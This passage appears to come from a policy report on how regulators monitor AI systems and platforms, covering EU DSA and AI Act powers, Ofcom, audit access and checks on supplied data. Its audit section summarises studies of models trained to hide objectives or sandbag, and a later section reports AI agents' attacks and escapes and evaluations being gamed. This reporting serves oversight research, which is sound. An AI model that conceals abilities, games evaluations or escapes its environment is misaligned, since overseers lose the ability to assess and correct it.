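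Direct access lets an overseer choose what to examine and when. An inspector with a login can run a search unannounced and follow up an odd result the same afternoon. If the overseer has to send a written request, the agency learns what interests the overseer and has time to prepare.

*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth-Ditlmann, 2019), a policy brief written with advice from a network of European oversight bodies, proposes seven tools, many of which depend on such access. Some overseers were already using some of them, and others come from financial supervision and IT security. Four would check an agency's databases partly automatically:

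- A pattern detector looks for improper searches, which might include an analyst looking up a former partner.
- A data-sharing alert tells the overseer when the agency passes data to a foreign service.
- A deletion monitor finds records that the agency has kept too long.
- An authorisation tracker follows data from the warrant that allowed their collection to their later use.

A deletion monitor can detect records that an agency has kept too long. Suppose an agency may keep one dataset for six months and another for a year, and an analyst merges them on 1 January. The agency should delete the first dataset's records on 1 July, but it might apply the longer limit to the whole merged file. The monitor can run every night, compare each record's expiry date with the current date and list expired records still in storage, so an inspector has to read only that list. This works only if every record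 keeps its origin and collection date after the merge, so the oversight body needs a say in how the agency designs its databases.

The remaining proposals are independent tests of the filters that remove legally protected people's data, a risk assessment to help overseers decide where to look, and regular talks with the telecoms companies whose cables the agencies tap. The talks can reveal errors that overseers with a login to an agency's database might miss, such as someone connecting the wrong cable. The brief presents the tools as additions to traditional inspections and does not measure how many violations they find.

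Direct access is also harder for an overseer to manage than a report. The overseer's staff must understand the agency's systems well enough to know what a search has missed, and inspectors who can browse everything need supervision themselves.

### What EU law gives regulators

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission or the national regulator where a platform is established can demand the data it needs to check compliance, but must give reasons and set a reasonable deadline. This applies to the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator can also require the platform to explain how its algorithms work, including those that recommend content. The same article provides separate access for approved researchers.

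Article 72 lets the Commission monitor these companies even when it does not suspect a breach. It may order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, require it to keep documents, and appoint outside experts to help. In January 2025 the Commission told X to preserve documents about future changes to its recommendation system until the end of that year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces so its staff could examine content moderation and the spread of posts directly. Access to a live interface comes close to direct query, but the Commission has to request it from each company separately. The Act's only general standing feed is the DSA Transparency Database, which collects platforms' stated reasons for moderation decisions.

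The AI Act does not give any authority continuous data on how high-risk systems or general-purpose models behave in use. Authorities receive incident reports, and annual reports from organisations that use face recognition on recorded footage, without having to ask. They must request anything else, and a request for a provider's logs must state reasons. Market surveillance authorities can also get remote access, including through a programming interface, to the data used to develop a high-risk system, which show how its provider trained and tested it but not how it has behaved in use.

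The Act does not appear to stop an authority from requesting the same logs every month, which would approximate a bulk transfer, but the authority would have to justify each request and the provider could contest each one. As a result, an authority that supervises a benefits or hiring system has to know enough to request the logs, while the Commission can order continuing access to a large social network's recommendation algorithm.

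### When real-time data are worth having

Faster data reduce harm only if somebody acts sooner because of them. If they do, a rough measure of the gain is:

benefit = harm per day × days saved × share of the harm that nobody can repair later

Real-time data are therefore worth having when harm happens quickly, is hard to reverse and can be stopped. If any of these conditions is missing, the data bring little or no benefit.

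Few failures cause harm as quickly as a trading fault. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute, and most of the trades stood. A nightly report would have come too late to limit the damage. Even a live feed to the SEC might not have helped much if an official had to notice the problem, find the right person and telephone them. Live data are most valuable to whoever can cut off the orders within seconds, normally the firm or the exchange. They do this with a "kill function". The regulator can investigate with data that arrive the next day or the next week.

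Bias in hiring is different, because no single rejection reveals it. Suppose a screening tool shortlists 20 per cent of applicants from one group and 15 per cent from another, equally qualified group. A standard formula gives the number of applicants an analyst needs from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

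An employer that receives ten applications from each group every working day would need 90 working days, or about four months, to reach 900 per group. A feed that delivers each decision within a second does not shorten this wait, but if 50 similar employers use the same tool, their pooled records reach 900 per group in two working days. For hiring, an overseer therefore gains more from wide coverage and consistent group data than from speed, and a monthly transfer from the tool's provider would be more useful than a live feed from one employer.

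Most systems lie somewhere between these two.

| Case | Fast? | Hard to reverse? | Stoppable in time? | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway trading program | Yes, within minutes | Yes | By the firm or exchange | Live data for them, daily transfer to the regulator |
| False polling information on election day | Yes, within hours | Yes, once polls close | Yes, if the platform responds | Temporary standing feed |
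| Scooter blocking a ramp | Yes, within hours | Partly | Yes | Standing feed of parked positions |
| Faulty benefits update | Within days | Partly | Yes | Daily transfer |
| Bias in hiring | Visible only over weeks or months | Yes, the job has gone | Only for later applicants | Monthly transfer covering many employers |

Cohen and colleagues give the election example as one in which regulators may want to watch a system in real time. The example also shows that a live feed need not be permanent. The need for live data is less clear in the benefits case. Moving from two-day-old data to live data would spare about 200 people a wrongful refusal. The agency could repay many of them later, but repayment would not make up for losing a home in the meantime. If deciding on an order takes 30 days, though, the overseer should shorten that delay first.

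### Objections to constant access

The most serious objection is that monitoring a system often means monitoring the public. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called the trading database a "honeypot" of sensitive investor information, and Randall reports that a data lapse at the SEC strengthened calls to remove investors' identities. Better Markets replies that hackers could find the same details at banks and brokers. That is true, but with a central copy, a single breach could expose millions of people's records. Replacing names with codes is a better answer, and so is leaving the data with the operator and searching them there.

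Limits on reusing monitoring data matter as much as keeping it secure. Cohen and colleagues want safeguards that keep the data out of unrelated criminal, immigration and national security investigations. Los Angeles promised to release scooter data to law enforcement only with a warrant, subpoena or other legal process. Allowing subpoenas weakens this promise, because many subpoenas in the United States don't need a judge's approval.

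Companies also fear that monitoring will expose their trade secrets. A complete record of orders can reveal a firm's trading strategy, and most of the exchanges that search the audit trail as regulators are themselves profit-making businesses. The SEC has asked whether their access raises conflicts of interest. These concerns are a reason to limit who may read the data and for what purpose. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows regulators to use the data only to check compliance and requires them to take trade secrets into account.

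Monitoring costs are hardest for small overseers to bear. Better Markets compares the audit trail's $156 million budget for this year with the industry's pre-tax earnings in 2024, which exceeded $75 billion. The budget is about 0.2 per cent of those earnings, which shows that the industry can afford the database but not that the database is worth the money. In Los Angeles, the same kind of fixed cost falls on four scooter companies and the city. LADOT (2025) reported that trip fees no longer covered the programme's costs, partly because many rides began or ended in areas where the city charges little or nothing. An overseer with a small market can save money by adopting a shared standard, as the other cities did, or by collecting monthly totals.

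An overseer may also collect data that nobody reads. The trading database received about 600 billion events per trading day in 2024, so software has to do nearly all the reading. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC has cut back functions that regulators seldom used. An overseer can avoid some of this waste by deciding, before it orders a feed, what it wants to learn from the data, what level will trigger an alert, and who must respond. An overseer that cannot name who must respond probably does not need the feed yet.

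An overseer that receives live data may also have to answer for what the data contained. If a disaster follows a warning in the data, an inquiry will ask why nobody acted, and the company may argue that the overseer knew and raised no objection. Some officials may therefore prefer not to receive the data, for much the same reason that Reed and colleagues give for firms monitoring themselves too little. Legislators can reduce this incentive by stating that receiving data does not mean approving what they show, and that the operator remains responsible for its system. The overseer can publish which data it checks, how often and with what thresholds, so that an inquiry can judge it against those commitments. It should still have to explain why its staff ignored an alert they saw.

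## Powers to demand information, inspect and test

Authorities under the AI Act receive little monitoring data without asking for it, so they rely mostly on their investigative powers to learn about a running system. An overseer usually starts with a voluntary request for information. If the answer is poor, the overseer can move on to a binding request, an order to keep data, interviews, an inspection and finally tests of the system's inner workings. The later steps are more intrusive and more burdensome for both sides, so the law attaches more conditions to them.

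The Act separates powers over AI systems from powers over general-purpose models, though one company may face both. For example, a company might build a model and sell a chatbot that runs on it. If the AI Office suspects that the chatbot does not tell users they are talking to a machine, it uses its powers over systems under Article 75a. If it suspects that the company never assessed whether the model could help criminals break into computer networks, it uses its powers over models under Articles 91 and 92. National authorities have powers over systems only, mainly under Article 74.

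The steps below apply to the systems that the AI Office supervises. The Act uses "operator" to mean providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.

| Step | What triggers it | Main limit | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary question | Any concern | No duty to answer | Formal request |
| Simple request | A supervisory task | No duty to answer, but any answer must be correct | Request by decision |
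| Request by decision | A supervisory task | Stated purpose and deadline; court review | Fine |
| Order to keep data | A need to assess compliance | Only data necessary for that | Article 75a names no specific penalty |
| Interview during an inspection | An inspection under way | Questions must fit the inspection's subject | Order to explain the system |
| Inspection | A supervisory task | Business premises in the EU; a judge's approval where national law requires it | Help from the national authority and, if needed, police |
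| Source code | Other checks have failed or run out | High-risk systems only | Request by decision, then a fine |

### From a friendly question to a binding one

Voluntary cooperation can achieve a lot. Before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But a company that offers access chooses the model, the date and the conditions, and can withdraw the offer.

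The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office make two kinds of formal request, set out in *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Both must state their legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. An operator may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, it risks a fine for incorrect or misleading information. If the AI Office makes the request by decision, the operator must reply and can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The operator can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

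An operator can answer a simple request truthfully but incompletely, and unless the omission is misleading, the AI Office must then request the rest by decision. If it expects evasion, it can save weeks by starting with a decision.

The AI Office can send either kind of request on its own initiative or after a complaint, without opening an investigation. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach only when it formally opens an investigation. It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

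It can also order an operator to keep any data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance, and the article sets no maximum period. An early order takes the overseer little effort and preserves evidence while access to it is in dispute. Article 74 gives national authorities no equivalent power. A national authority that suspected a problem with the invented benefits tool in April would therefore do better to request the March logs at once, because the agency might delete them before the inquiry took shape.

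### Interviews and inspections

During an inspection, AI Office staff may enter an operator's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They may also ask the operator's employees to explain documents and facts, and record the answers. These interviews can be more useful than the files. For example, an engineer can say which dashboards the team actually uses, which a technical manual is unlikely to mention.

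If someone obstructs the visit, the national authority must help the AI Office and can call in the police. Some countries also require a judge's authorisation, which the AI Office can seek as a precaution. The judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, but cannot decide whether the inspection is needed or demand papers from the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

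A regulator that inspects a company's premises may still not get the data it asks for. In December 2025, the Commission inspected the online marketplace Temu in Ireland without notice, in a case under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The law firm Sorainen reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its organisation, IT systems and business records, and so may have obstructed the investigation.

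The power of entry is also limited to premises in the EU, while many of the largest AI developers have their engineers and much of their computing elsewhere. An inspector at a European sales office might find no one who can explain how the system works. Article 75a also allows remote inspections, which may matter more for such companies, but the operator has to open the connection.

National authorities have similar powers under the EU's general product-safety enforcement law, Regulation 2019/1020. They can inspect without notice, or buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do both remotely. An official could sign up for a hiring tool in the name of an invented firm and submit test CVs. The provider would get no warning, so it could not prepare a special version, and the official would see what an ordinary customer sees.

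### Documents, datasets and, occasionally, source code

*Article 74* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to give national authorities full access to their documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system. Authorities may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to their tasks, and any remote access to the data must have security safeguards.

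Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons and satisfy two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests, audits and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. It first reads the documentation, in which the provider claims that career gaps do not affect the score. It then checks the training data and finds few applicants with gaps. It sends the tool 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for a year's leave, and the CV with the gap scores lower in 800 of them. That result may be enough to show a breach, in which case the authority cannot have the code because it does not need it. It can ask for the code if the provider blames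 another part of the program and the tests cannot show whether the provider is right.

The second condition protects trade secrets and spares the authority from reading code it does not need. It also causes delay, because a provider can prolong the earlier checks by answering each request on the last permitted day, and the authority must show at every stage that they have failed before it can move on.

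Even with access to the source code, an authority may learn little about a system built by machine learning. The program that runs a neural network can be short and generic, because most of what the network has learned lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Article 74's source-code provision does not mention weights, so an authority could win a long dispute over code and obtain only the least informative part of the system.

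These powers also have little to work on until the high-risk requirements begin to apply in December 2027.

### Access to general-purpose models

Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

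Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It may do so when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consult the AI Board first. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Neither article includes a power to enter premises.

The original Act said only that the AI Office could request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That left providers room to argue about what counted as enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before enforcement began, removes much of that room. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and under Article 2 it may include:

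- the model's source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The last item is the most useful because it gives the AI Office a benchmark it can check. A provider's claim that a certain kind of test is impossible or unsafe fails if its own researchers run that test every week.

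Each access decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. These details can determine whether a test is feasible. For example, sending a model 3 million prompts takes about 35 days at one prompt a second, but a little over eight hours at 100 a second.

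The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions as they arrived and work out what the AI Office suspected. It could then patch only the few weaknesses being tested, or train the next version on the questions so that it passed without becoming safer.

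However, companies also use access logs to notice when someone is copying their model weights. If weights leaked during an evaluation with logging switched off, the provider could not tell whether the evaluators, its own staff or an outside hacker was responsible. The Regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log, but the Commission would be wise to keep one and store it where the provider cannot read it until the evaluation is over.

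The AI Office may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must check whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

Access ordered by the Commission answers one complaint about evaluations that companies arrange themselves. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises an evaluators' forum whose independence rules cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current report. The company loses most of that leverage when the Commission orders the access. It keeps some, because an expert who also does private evaluations may still hope for a future contract or job with the company. The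 12-month check covers only past ties, although experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment.

### The first requests to model providers

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. That is consistent with an interview published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

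That interview, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, describes two groups of recipients. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name them, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

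The safety questions covered four matters:

- how the company stops people, or an AI, from stealing the model
- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors use of the model after release

Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55. Constantin adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

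The requests were titled "Simple request for information". That resembles the optional kind in Article 75a, but that article covers AI systems and these requests concerned models. Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, and that the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not, after which the company risks a fine.

Press reports date the EU's requests for information differently, partly because the Commission later asked more questions. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the EU wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks by their AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also dates these requests to October. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies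 for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had both companies' replies and was assessing them. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", so the "investigation" in earlier headlines was not yet a formal proceeding. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Even before they open, the Implementing Regulation lets the AI Office demand access to a model and, in urgent cases, order interim measures.

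The same report describes a possible way around the exemption for research and testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The AI Office would then pursue the company over its risk assessment instead of the test itself. This argument is reasonable for a model already on the market, because the duty to assess its risks clearly applies, but weaker for a model the company has never released.

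### What Ofcom can demand

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom powers that overlap with the AI Office's but go further in some respects. Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, and can require a company to generate information that does not yet exist. For example, if a platform has never measured how often its recommendation system shows self-harm videos to teenagers, Ofcom can require it to do so.

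Ofcom can also require a platform to run a test or demonstration while officials watch remotely in real time, but must give at least seven days' notice. For example, Ofcom might ask a video platform to create an account for a fictitious 13-year-old, play ten videos about dieting on it, and show officials what the system recommends next. Officials would then see the system's response directly instead of relying on the platform's written description, although a platform with a week's warning could adjust the system beforehand. An undercover account avoids that problem but cannot show why the system chose a video.

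During an investigation, Ofcom can summon a company's managers and employees to an interview. It can commission a report from an outside specialist, known as a "skilled person", at the company's expense. It can also enter business premises in the UK, with a warrant if necessary, and carry out audits.

A company commits an offence if it ignores an information notice from Ofcom, knowingly gives false information, destroys what Ofcom has asked for, or encrypts it so that Ofcom cannot understand it. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is responsible for the answer, and a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to ensure compliance can face up to two years in prison. This gives the manager a strong reason to see that the answer is complete. The AI Act provides for fines but no prison sentences.

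Ofcom's power to demand information works best on companies with people or assets in Britain. The American message board 4chan did not answer Ofcom's requests. When Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

### How much access is enough?

An evaluator with black-box access can only give a system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the system's internals, such as its weights and the activity inside the network as it produces an answer. Two papers from 2024 set out the debate over which kind of access an auditor needs.

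Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing from outside gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture. With access to the weights, evaluators can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. They can look for signs of knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

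In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur treated black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They favoured it as a starting point because it protects trade secrets and personal data and makes audits quicker and easier to standardise. To decide what more an auditor needs, they compared an audit with a statistical hypothesis test and with a trial. The auditor starts from a specific claim, such as "this tool treats men and women alike", and the access needed depends on what evidence would be enough to reject it.

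These positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur allow for deeper access and Casper and colleagues do not say that every audit needs full access. They differ mainly over how much access auditors should have by default. If auditors must justify each step beyond black-box access, they need to know roughly what they are looking for, but nobody has thought of some of the worst faults.

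Arithmetic shows where black-box testing works well. Common faults are easy to find this way, and the paired CVs above are a black-box test. For rare faults the number of tests grows quickly. If a fault appears at random in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, an evaluator must run about 3 ÷ *p* tests, where *p* is the proportion of cases in which the fault occurs. A fault that occurs in one case in 100 requires about 300 tests, and one that occurs in one case in a million requires about 3 million. The formula does not hold if the system can recognise a test and behave differently, because the evaluator then learns nothing new from more tests of the same kind.

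*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested this directly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train it, and challenged four teams to discover that aim. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but there were only four teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. Searching the training data helped those teams considerably, so an overseer might gain a lot from the data alone.

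White-box access does not guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose and another try to identify them. Black-box methods failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Methods that read the model's internal activity looked more promising but could be fooled. Further training was the most reliable way to bring out the hidden ability, and a single correct example was enough. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, which made them look as if they had.

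Researchers deliberately put the faults in all of these models, and faults that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. Still, the results favour the approach in the Implementing Regulation, which lets the AI Office match its access to the purpose of each evaluation, up to the level the provider's own staff have. Black-box tests and good outcome data will often be enough for a hiring tool, but if a model might conceal what it can do, an overseer must be able to retrain a copy to use the most effective test so far.

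### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reason to worry about wider access, because each new person or computer with access to a model's weights creates another chance of theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards. An overseer that asks companies how they prevent theft of their models, as the AI Office did in August, should expect them to ask how it secures its own computers.

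The Implementing Regulation protects business secrets partly through its rules on experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their security arrangements. The expert must maintain those arrangements and keep business secrets confidential throughout the appointment. The Regulation also restricts access to the Commission's file if a case moves towards a fine. A company that receives preliminary findings may ask to see the file, which could contain other firms' confidential documents. As a rule, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted versions, and they may not pass the contents on to their client.

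Evaluators can examine a model without its weights leaving the company. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work in a secure room at the company, or send their analysis programs to run on the company's computers and receive only the results. The second method gives them most of the benefits of white-box access, but the company still controls the computers, so evaluators need some way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public uses.

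## Checking that the data supplied are true

Most monitoring data come from the organisation under supervision. For example, benefits agencies count their own refusals and platforms report their own removals. The figures may be wrong because someone is hiding something, or because of a bug or a badly worded form. A true account can also leave out important facts, as when the robotaxi company Cruise gave regulators an incomplete description of a crash in 2023.

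| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation with a second source | Totals or categories that disagree | Which source is wrong, and anything missing from both |
| Independent sampling | Wrong entries and misstated rates | Cases missing from the list that the overseer draws from |
| Unannounced check | How the system behaves without preparation | Behaviour on other days |
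| Artificial accounts | What the system does for one type of user | How many real users get the same treatment |
| Data donated by users | What real people received | The experience of people who did not volunteer |
| Tamper-evident log | Changes to a record after its creation | Whether the record was true to begin with |

### Comparing two accounts of the same events

Reconciliation is usually the cheapest method. The overseer checks a reported figure against another record of the same events, such as a benefits agency's reported refusals against payment records. The second record should ideally come from a different source, but comparing two reports from the same source can also reveal discrepancies.

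Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, checked whether the parts of each of Instagram's EU reports added up to its total, whether the report agreed with other sources, and whether it was consistent with the previous period. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions held 12.6 million for the same period. The fourth report listed 18.5 million, while the database held 23.7 million. Different definitions could explain a steady gap, but they are less likely to explain one that changes direction.

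That database, the DSA Transparency Database, has received the most thorough checks of this kind. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to submit a record, called a statement of reasons, whenever they restrict a user's content or account. The record gives the grounds, the type of content, the dates and whether software made the decision, but not the content itself. In September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion records from the previous six months.

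Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the EU's eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. They looked for implausible entries and compared the records with each platform's transparency report.

| Platform | Its database records | Its transparency report |
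|---|---|---|
| X | No automation at all | Software involved in 74% of actions on accounts and 37% on content |
| X | 466,000 records in 100 days | About 2 million actions in 54 days |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% automatic |
| Facebook and Instagram | No fully automated decisions | Heavy use of full automation |

X had the most inconsistencies. According to its records, it always acted on the day a user posted the content, without software, and 99.8 per cent of the content was synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. Pinterest's reports largely agreed with its records. The reports and the records covered periods that only partly overlapped, so some of the discrepancies may reflect real changes in moderation.

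### Why a mismatch does not prove intent

None of these inconsistencies proves that a platform meant to mislead. Snapchat reported a few hundred notices from "trusted flaggers" before any organisation had been officially appointed as one under EU law. Snapchat already ran its own programme under the same name, and Trujillo and colleagues concluded that it had probably made an honest mistake. Facebook and Instagram may have read the form differently. The database's guidance defined a fully automated decision as one with no human involvement in the whole process, but did not say where that process began. Meta, which owns both platforms, has staff who check the software's general accuracy, and may have counted those checks as human involvement.

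Clearer forms have not solved the problem. In July 2025 the EU introduced standard templates for transparency reports and aligned the database's categories with them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the comparison with 630 million records from the second half of 2025 and still found inconsistencies for all eight platforms. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content under its terms of service, but the database held only 170,000. Its two figures for advertisements nearly matched, at 48 and 49 million, which suggests that the problem was in how YouTube reported user content.

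The same study checked user numbers against official population statistics. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, where residents, businesses and foreign tourists together number about 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, said that privacy protections could lead it to count one person on several devices more than once. User numbers determine which platforms face the strictest DSA duties. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, officials may use sources besides the platforms' own counts.

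Comparing two of a platform's reports cannot show which is right or reveal an action missing from both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) therefore proposes also checking the reports against the platform's internal data. Outside researchers rarely get such data, but the Commission can demand them. If the reports disagree, the Commission has good reason to request, say, 200 decisions and trace each one from the internal log to the public record.

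*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) reports duplicate records and records in which the platform apparently moderated content before it was published. The database could and should reject both automatically when platforms submit them.

### How many records to sample

Suppose the benefits agency reports that it refused 45 per cent of claims from people with irregular earnings in March, when it really refused 50 per cent. To check, the overseer draws claims at random and counts the refusal letters. The result will differ somewhat from the true rate by chance. In 95 per cent of samples the difference will be no larger than:

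margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of records. At a rate of 50 per cent, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so:

- With 100 records, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points.
- With 1,000 records, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.96 × 0.0158 = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The 5-point misstatement is well within the margin of error for a sample of 100 records and clearly outside the margin for 1,000. The smaller sample would detect it only about one time in six, and the larger nearly nine times in ten. A sample of 385 has a 5-point margin but would still miss the misstatement half the time, because chance moves the result towards the reported figure as often as away from it. An 80 per cent chance of detection requires about 780 records.

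Any minimum sample size has to apply to each group the overseer wants to check. People with irregular earnings make up a tenth of the agency's claimants, so 1,000 records drawn from all claims would include only about 100 of theirs. The total number of claims hardly affects the sample size needed unless the sample takes up a large share of them.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes that auditors flag any figure based on too few records. It acknowledges that this would also flag organisations that have few cases. If an employer has only 80 applicants and so cannot meet a minimum of, say, 1,000 records, an overseer can read all 80.

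The overseer should choose the records itself from a complete numbered list. It also needs to check that no claims are missing from the list, perhaps by looking up some that were appealed to a tribunal, because a missing claim can never be sampled.

### Checking from the user's side

An overseer can also collect evidence without asking the company. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, ran one artificial account on TikTok and one on Instagram around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The accounts saved over 4,000 recommended posts in more than 200 hours of scrolling. The researchers found only about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts in the data services that the platforms offer to approved researchers.

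The missing posts made the official data incomplete, but not necessarily false. For example, Meta's service left out accounts below a certain number of followers. Two accounts that mostly viewed political content are also weak evidence of what millions of other users saw.

AI Forensics' *Tiktok's Research API* (2025) describes a check of TikTok's research service against videos from data that real users had donated. The service had no information on one in eight of these videos, including statements by TikTok's chief executive with more than 30 million views. But users who donate data may differ from those who don't, and posts can disappear before anyone donates them. An artificial account avoids the second problem by saving each post as it appears.

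Even when a post is available, the numbers attached to it can be wrong. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, found that TikTok's service gave lower view counts, and higher comment and share counts, than they had collected by hand. An earlier comparison, in Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, found that comment counts were inflated because the service was adding the number of times users had saved a video to the number of comments. TikTok promised to fix the error.

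### Logs that reveal later changes

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, short codes that a program calculates from each record's contents. Changing a single digit in a record changes its hash. The program also includes the previous entry's hash in each calculation, so if someone edits a refusal logged on 3 March in June, the stored hashes from that entry onwards no longer match the recalculated ones.

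The agency can send the latest hash to the overseer every night. Months later, the overseer can use it to check the whole log, without having held any claimant's data. This would expose the kind of bulk editing before an audit that one employee described in Chappidi and colleagues' survey. When the retention period ends, the agency can delete a record but keep its hash, so that later entries can still be checked. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) recommend hashing the files that platforms submit under the DSA.

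Hashes cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded. If payroll data put the claimant's income at €2,400 when she earned €1,600, the log will preserve the wrong figure. Hashes also cannot show that the system logged every case, so the overseer still has to compare the log with another source.

### Why one inspection says little about later behaviour

An inspector who tested the benefits system on 20 February would have found nothing wrong, and nobody would have deceived the inspector, because the faulty update did not arrive until 1 March.

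Even an unannounced check covers only one moment. If a fault appears on one day in ten, a check on a random day has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and twelve such checks have a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²). In Burnat and Davidson's simulations of strategic reporting, undisclosed audit dates and minimum sample sizes each exposed misreporting that audits without them missed.

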